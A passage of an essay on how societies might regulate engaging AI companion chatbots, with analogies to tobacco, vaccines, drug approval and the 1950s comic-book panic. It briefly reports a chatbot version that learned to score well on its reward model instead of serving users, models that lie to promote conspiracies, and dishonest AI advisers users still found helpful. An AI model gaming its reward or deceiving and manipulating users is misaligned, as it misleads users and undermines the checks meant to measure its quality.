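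Optimizing harder can also backfire. Researchers trained one of Meta's eight versions too aggressively, and it lowered depth by 2.9%. It had learned to score well on the reward model instead of pleasing users, and Meta has since limited how far each version may go. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial preferred a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot to an intense one, much as gull chicks lost interest in rods that were too thick. But the typical model released in 2025 was still less relationship-seeking than the most appealing version, and models were getting warmer each year. Companies could therefore still make chatbots more attractive by continuing in the same direction.

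The biggest weakness of the diminishing-returns argument is that it applies to one kind of product at a time. Kuaishou's small gains suggest that short video may be close to its limit, but we can't infer from them how compelling a companion with a voice and a face might become. Tobacco companies could not have made pipes much more addictive, but cigarettes were a different product, with smoke that people could easily inhale. AI could help companies invent new kinds of products more often, as well as improve existing ones.

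### Rules that do not depend on the version

Rules do not always have to change as fast as the products they cover. The British sugar levy taxes any drink above a certain sugar content, including drinks invented after Parliament passed the law. Likewise, a court can hold a company responsible for harm caused by any version of its chatbot, and the chatbot laws of New York and California apply to every new version. Rules that name a particular feature, such as endless scrolling, become outdated much faster.

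Some rules about output may also work across many models. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI model that argued for or against it. Models allowed to lie could strengthen belief as well as weaken it. Instructing a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote them. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that limiting the length and speed of replies might also reduce AI's persuasive advantage, though it would make chatbots less useful for everything else.

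People can also learn defenses that apply to more than one product. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a small amount of teaching helps. Kulveit and colleagues may therefore be too pessimistic if they assume each new threat needs its own defense.

Choosing what a rule should measure is harder. Many British soft drinks now contain just less sugar than the levy's threshold, and a company with AI could find ways to barely comply with a rule much faster. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, the chatbot rewarded only for agreement also reduced the distress that users expressed, but only because they wrote shorter messages and revealed less about themselves. A regulator who required chatbots to reduce expressed distress would have approved that version.

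## Can the defenses be made faster, and at what cost?

Societies could save the most time in noticing harm and agreeing on its cause, the slowest stage with cigarettes. Early tests and public reports can work in medicine, but there is much less evidence that they work for chatbots and social media. Acting early also means acting on more false alarms. In the 1950s, for example, Americans blamed comic books for juvenile crime and severely damaged the comics industry. The best responses to early evidence are therefore measures that are easy to reverse.

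### Where the years go

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes adaptation to a new technology as a cycle of three steps. A society identifies and assesses a risk, chooses a response, and then carries it out and measures whether it works. People use the results to start the next cycle.

The risk of cigarettes was recognized about 44 years after mass adoption. The first effective response came four years later, and consumption took another 32 years to halve. Better research and bolder officials could have greatly shortened the initial 44 years, but they could have done less to speed the fall in consumption, because millions of addicted smokers still had to quit.

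Bernardi and colleagues focus mainly on responses that don't change the AI system itself, because restricting developers gets harder as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If a large company withdraws a companion chatbot, a small one may soon be able to sell a copy. Society can still make potentially harmful use less likely, prevent harm when that use occurs, or limit the damage afterward. For companion chatbots, this might mean an age limit, an alert to parents when a child chats all night, and treatment for people who have become dependent.

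### Finding harm sooner

A tobacco researcher could buy a pack of cigarettes and test it, but a chatbot researcher needs records of what the chatbot wrote to each user and which version was running, and usually only the company has them. According to the University of Cambridge, the psychologist Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University describe a vicious circle in which companies underfund safety research and withhold data, so independent scientists cannot produce causal evidence in time, and the companies then cite the lack of evidence to resist regulation.

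The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest platforms. The rules for nonpublic data took effect only in October 2025, too recently to show whether they speed up research. Access doesn't guarantee quick results either. Before the 2020 American election, Meta worked with outside researchers on a trial in which about 35,000 people gave up Facebook or Instagram for one week or six. The longer break improved people's emotional state slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues didn't release these results until 2025, by which time both apps had changed a great deal.

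Companies already run randomized tests of new versions, mainly to see whether people use them more. They could use the same tests to check for harm before a full release. In a four-week trial, for example, Kirk and colleagues found signs of attachment that a one-week test of engagement would have missed.

Tests of this size can find common problems but not rare ones. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of users who sleep badly from 10% to 15%. A company needs about 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the chatbot instead doubles the yearly risk of a psychiatric emergency from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the company needs about 235,000 people in each group for a year.

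Trials can miss rare harms, so someone has to keep watching after a product is released. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhea in infants, shows how well this can work. In trials before approval, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 others developed a dangerous bowel blockage, a difference that chance could easily explain. The United States licensed the vaccine in August 1998. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of the blockage, and the CDC told doctors to stop using the vaccine while it investigated. Further studies confirmed a risk of roughly one extra case per 10,000 infants, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October.

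Orben and Matias want public registries for digital harms too. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* adds that people who have had bad experiences feel dismissed when experts ask them to wait for more evidence. But registries are better for raising suspicions than for confirming them. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some will fall ill by coincidence, and a widely reported lawsuit would bring in more complaints even if the product had not changed. AI's part in a harm is also often indirect and hard to trace, whereas doctors knew the date of every RotaShield dose.

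Even good trials may leave the question open. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) note that observational studies of social media often find worrying associations, while randomized trials tend to find small, conflicting or no effects. One reason may be that most trials change the habits of individuals rather than whole communities. Bursztyn and colleagues found that a student who quits TikTok alone is in a very different position from one whose whole campus quits. Researchers could better estimate the effect on a community by randomizing whole schools or towns, though that would take longer and cost more.

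### Deciding before the proof is complete

Orben and Matias would lower the amount of evidence officials need before testing a remedy, and lower it further when a company obstructs research. Scientists would then test safer designs while still investigating the harm. This might have helped with cigarettes, where governments spent years debating the cause before they tried anything.

Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, would require companies to prove that AI companions are safe before selling them, as drugmakers must, and would let regulators recall companions already on the market until the makers fixed them. Her main argument is that a company that makes its companion less addictive will lose users to competitors unless they have to do the same.

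Requiring approval before sale famously kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, largely out of the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the manufacturer for better safety data and never approved the drug, so the country had only 17 known cases, mostly from samples and foreign prescriptions. In 1962 Congress passed a stricter law, sponsored by Senator Estes Kefauver, that also made companies prove their drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the law had reduced the number of new drugs by more than half, though other researchers dispute how much of the decline it caused.

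E-cigarettes are a closer but less encouraging comparison with chatbots. American law requires companies to get the FDA's permission before they sell a new tobacco product. By the deadline in September 2020, companies had applied to sell more than six million products, most of them flavors and strengths of vaping liquid. By mid-2024 the FDA had authorized 34 e-cigarette products, while shops openly sold thousands of unauthorized ones. A regulator that had to approve every version of every chatbot would soon be as far behind. To keep up, it would have to approve a company's testing methods instead and reserve full reviews for large changes, such as adding a voice or a memory.

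A general duty of care applies to every version of a product, because it requires a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, whatever it sells. Britain imposed such a duty on employers in 1974, and fatal injuries to employees have since fallen by more than 80%. The duty explains only part of that fall, because far fewer people now work in mines and steelworks. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* describes some American proposals for a duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies to make users emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Courts would have to distinguish dependence from affection, which could take years.

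A regulator that already has the power to act, as Italy's privacy authority did when it blocked ChatGPT, does not have to wait for a legislature. Synthetic drugs were harder to regulate because chemists altered the molecule whenever a government banned one. In 2014 the EU's early warning system recorded 101 new drugs, about two a week. Britain already allowed ministers to ban a drug for up to a year while experts assessed it, and in 2016 it banned the sale of nearly all psychoactive substances, with exceptions such as alcohol and nicotine. A 2018 Home Office review found that hundreds of shops had stopped selling these drugs and that fewer people in the general population used them. But street dealers had taken over much of the trade, and many homeless people kept using synthetic cannabis.

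When British law defined drugs by their effect on the mind, shops could no longer get around bans by selling redesigned versions. A law on chatbots could similarly name an outcome, such as lost sleep, instead of a feature. But outcomes are harder to measure than features, and a company could dispute that its product caused them.

### Tools on the user's side

Software can put a decision into effect overnight. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) proposes that parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for this setting and block the child from that content. Parents would do this once for each device, and adults would not have to upload identity documents.

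People tend to keep default settings. Meta reported in 2025 that 97% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had kept the protections it switched on for them. However, these users need a parent's permission to loosen the settings, and the figure does not show whether the protections made anyone better off.

The evidence is better for limits people set for themselves. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave some of about 2,000 American adults an app that let them set daily limits on their own phone use. Over twelve weeks, the app reduced their time on social media, web browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Nobody paid them to use the limits, so many evidently wanted help with self-control. The app meant they didn't have to resist each temptation separately.

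AI can also filter what a platform shows. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested a browser extension that used a language model to reorder people's feeds on X without the company's cooperation. For ten days before the 2024 American election, it moved hostile political posts down the feeds of some of the 1,256 participants. Those participants' feelings toward the other party warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment concerned hostility, not overuse, and the extension worked only in a web browser, while most people scroll on their phones. Still, the experiment shows that a user's own software can change a feed quickly and measurably affect the user's attitudes.

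A similar assistant could warn people when another AI system was steering them. They need the warning, since most users in Sabour and colleagues' experiment rated even the dishonest advisers as helpful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends developing AI systems for defense and teaching the public to recognize manipulation. But a company that sells both a companion and the tool that warns users about it has a conflict of interest. Any filter that can recognize persuasive messages could also help someone write them.

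### How resilient are societies now?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines resilience as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to the harms of AI. For example, media literacy helps people resist fake and manipulative content, detection software helps platforms keep working despite it, corrections help repair the damage, and liability laws change what companies do next time.

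They found little concrete evidence that most such measures work against AI. Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while software for detecting AI-generated content is still at an early stage. One reason is a lack of funding, because the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that no single company or agency gains much by paying for it. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million fund for societal resilience, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. Larger pledges have followed, but it is too early to see results.

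Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may commit themselves to measures that do not work if they act too early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data.

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, try to measure how ready a country is. They look at its vulnerability (the conditions that expose it to harm), its coping capacity (what it can do right after a shock) and its adaptive capacity (its longer-term policies). In a trial on Australia, they found gaps in medical stockpiles and in the cybersecurity workforce. But much of the data was out of date, and they had no standard to compare it with, so they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough.

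The framework so far covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues leave emotional dependence and over-reliance on AI to future work, so the framework cannot yet show how ready a country is for a superstimulus. Useful measures might include how often teenagers see friends in person, how long patients wait for addiction treatment, and whether researchers can get data from companies.

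In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapt the framework to judge companies that deploy AI agents, and first apply it to Microsoft, using its public documents. They warn that talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable and leave everyone else to adjust to it. Hendlin objected to blaming weak-willed consumers for much the same reason.

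### Comic books and the cycle of panics

In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared their listening to an alcoholic's drinking. Orben (2020) uses this case in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* to show how familiar today's worries are. In her account, the public becomes alarmed about a new technology, and politicians take up the cause but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have little theory from earlier technologies to build on. Before they reach useful conclusions, another technology arrives and the cycle begins again.

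Comic books came under attack in the 1950s. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that they helped turn children into criminals, and in April 1954 he told a Senate subcommittee that Hitler was "a beginner" compared with the industry. Most other experts disagreed, according to *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954* (Hastings, 2022). Senator Kefauver, who later sponsored the drug law, argued with the publisher William Gaines about whether a cover showing a severed head was in good taste.

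Wertham drew his evidence largely from troubled children he and his colleagues treated. But surveys at the time suggested that over 90% of American children read comics, so nearly all young offenders would have read them even if comics had no effect on crime. Carol Tilley, a library scholar who examined his files after they opened in 2010, also found that he had changed children's ages, altered their words and left out other causes. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW! Library prof bops doc who K.O.’d comic book industry* describes a 13-year-old girl whose truancy Wertham blamed on comics. He did not mention that she belonged to a gang, had a reading disability and had run away from home, or that he had never met her.

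Publishers responded quickly, adopting a strict code in October 1954, six months after the first hearing. By the end of December, its administrator had ordered changes to 5,656 drawings, a quarter of them to make women look less curvy. The code banned vampires, werewolves and disrespect for the police, and it soon drove Gaines out of comic books. Connecticut banned the sale of crime and horror comics to anyone under 18. Youth violence remained a problem, and politicians later blamed it on television and video games. Yet some publishers followed the code until 2011, 57 years after it was adopted.

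Orben suggests a "science court" of experts who recommend a policy on the evidence available, rather than wait for certainty, while other researchers monitor the results and correct mistakes. She draws on the philosopher David Collingridge, who argued that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects, and that by the time they understand those effects, society has built too much around the technology to change it easily.

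### The case against alarm over addiction and chatbots

Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026) argues that calling heavy use an addiction can do harm. In a survey it describes, about 2% of adult Instagram users had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction, while 18% felt at least somewhat addicted. In an experiment by the same researchers, people who first read a warning that social media is addictive felt less in control of their use and blamed themselves more. If most heavy use is habit, changing one's surroundings, for example by keeping the phone in another room, may help more than treatment.

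This is a better reason to choose words carefully than to do nothing. The experiment measured how people felt after about two minutes of reading, not whether they used Instagram more. If the survey's 2% held for all of the app's roughly three billion users, 60 million people would be at risk. The case for limits also doesn't depend on addiction, since many students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment stayed on the apps for fear of missing out.

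Ambrose, who works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects to the rush of chatbot laws. American state legislatures introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026). She thinks many bills simply copy the age checks and bans used for social media. Some define chatbots so broadly that they would cover Siri or a shop's online help chat. She also expects vague duties to prevent "harm" to make companies cautious, so they might block teenagers from finding information about depression or eating disorders.

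She does accept that children's suicides show a need for some rules, such as requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Otherwise she would rely mainly on parental controls, education and more research. Parental controls suit families that want different things, but they depend on parents knowing what their children are using, and many Australian parents did not know.

The standard reply is that proof came late for cigarettes too, long after the epidemic had begun. The psychologist Mitchell Prinstein made a similar case to the US Senate, saying there was no need to wait for long-term studies of AI because decades of research on adolescents already pointed to the urgent risks (Prinstein, 2025). After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* also draws on what adults have observed, citing a survey in which 44% of American parents named social media as the worst influence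 on teenagers' mental health.

But many parents in 1954 were just as sure about comics. Cigarettes were deadly before there was proof, but that doesn't mean products without proof against them usually are. Professional scientific organizations have reached different conclusions about social media's effect on adolescents and recommended different policies, according to *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026).

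### How much to trust an early warning

Suppose companies release 1,000 new products and 100 of them are seriously harmful. An early test catches 80% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It flags 80 harmful products and 180 harmless ones, so only 31% of the flagged products are harmful. False alarms outnumber correct ones because there are nine times as many harmless products as harmful ones.

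| Test | Harmful products flagged | Harmless products flagged | Share of flagged products that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 20% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Same test, with a second independent test of flagged products | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 95 | 45 | 68% |

A permanent ban on everything the first test flagged would remove 180 harmless products to stop 80 harmful ones. The ban would be worthwhile only if a harmful product did more than 2.25 times as much damage as a harmless one did good. With the most accurate test, a ban would be worthwhile even if a harmful product did only about half as much damage as a harmless one did good.

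Suppose the government pauses sales of the flagged products for six months and tests them again. The second test would clear 144 of the 180 harmless products, which could return to the shops. It would also clear 16 harmful ones, so someone would have to keep monitoring all the cleared products. Real tests are seldom fully independent, because a second study may repeat the mistakes of the first. Even so, a pause does far less damage than a permanent ban if the alarm is false.

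While the evidence is still early, a government should therefore choose measures it can undo, such as a temporary order, a change of default, a release to a small group first, or a law that expires unless the legislature renews it. Stronger measures can follow if the evidence holds up. If the possible harm is irreversible, such as a child's death, a strict measure may be right from the start, but it should still have a review date.

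Some measures are harder to reverse than they look. Repealing an age-check law, for example, does not undo a leak of people's identity documents. Even the careful response to RotaShield had a downside. Other vaccines against the same virus did not arrive until 2006. In the meantime, the virus killed hundreds of thousands of children a year, mostly in poor countries, where RotaShield's benefits would probably have far outweighed its risk.

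### Withdrawing behind a filter

Families who do not trust governments or companies to protect them can withdraw together. The Old Order Amish, who limit their use of modern technology, have done this for generations. Bassett, Schneider and Huntington studied 98 Amish adults in Ontario in 2004 and found that none of the men and only 9% of the women were obese. Hard farm work explains much of that, but this work is part of the way of life the community protects. Withdrawing as a group also makes it easier to stay off social media, which people keep using because their friends do, since an Amish teenager's friends don't have phones either.

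Until now, parents in isolated communities have had to check every book and film, accept duller substitutes, and limit their children's chances of a well-paid job. AI could remove most of these burdens. It could write thousands of gripping novels that fit a community's beliefs, teach calculus without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. If AI also did most paid work, members would have even less need to deal with outsiders. More people may want to isolate themselves as commercial products and propaganda become more persuasive, and some of their fears will be justified.

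The burden falls most heavily on children, who did not choose the community. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Amish parents could take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that the Court should have considered what the children wanted. Amish teenagers can at least see the outside world, but a child whose books, lessons and friends all came through one filter might never learn that other ways of living exist.

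A closed community also finds it harder to discover its own mistakes. In 2014 two Amish men brought measles home to Ohio from aid work in the Philippines, and 383 people caught it, nearly all of them Amish and most unvaccinated. Health workers then vaccinated more than 10,000 people, which shows that many residents were willing to change their minds when someone brought them information and a vaccine. An AI filter that classified outside medical advice as a threat could have kept both from reaching them. Whoever controlled the filter could also use it to manipulate the people it was meant to protect.

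People can get much of the protection without isolating themselves from the outside world. Families can agree with their neighbors to keep phones out of schools and bedrooms, and adults can use filters that they can inspect and switch off. Children need more than the ability to opt out, since a right to leave means little to someone with no outside friends, no useful qualifications and no idea what life is like elsewhere. A community that wants to keep its customs without trapping its children would have to let them learn about the alternatives before they decide whether to stay.
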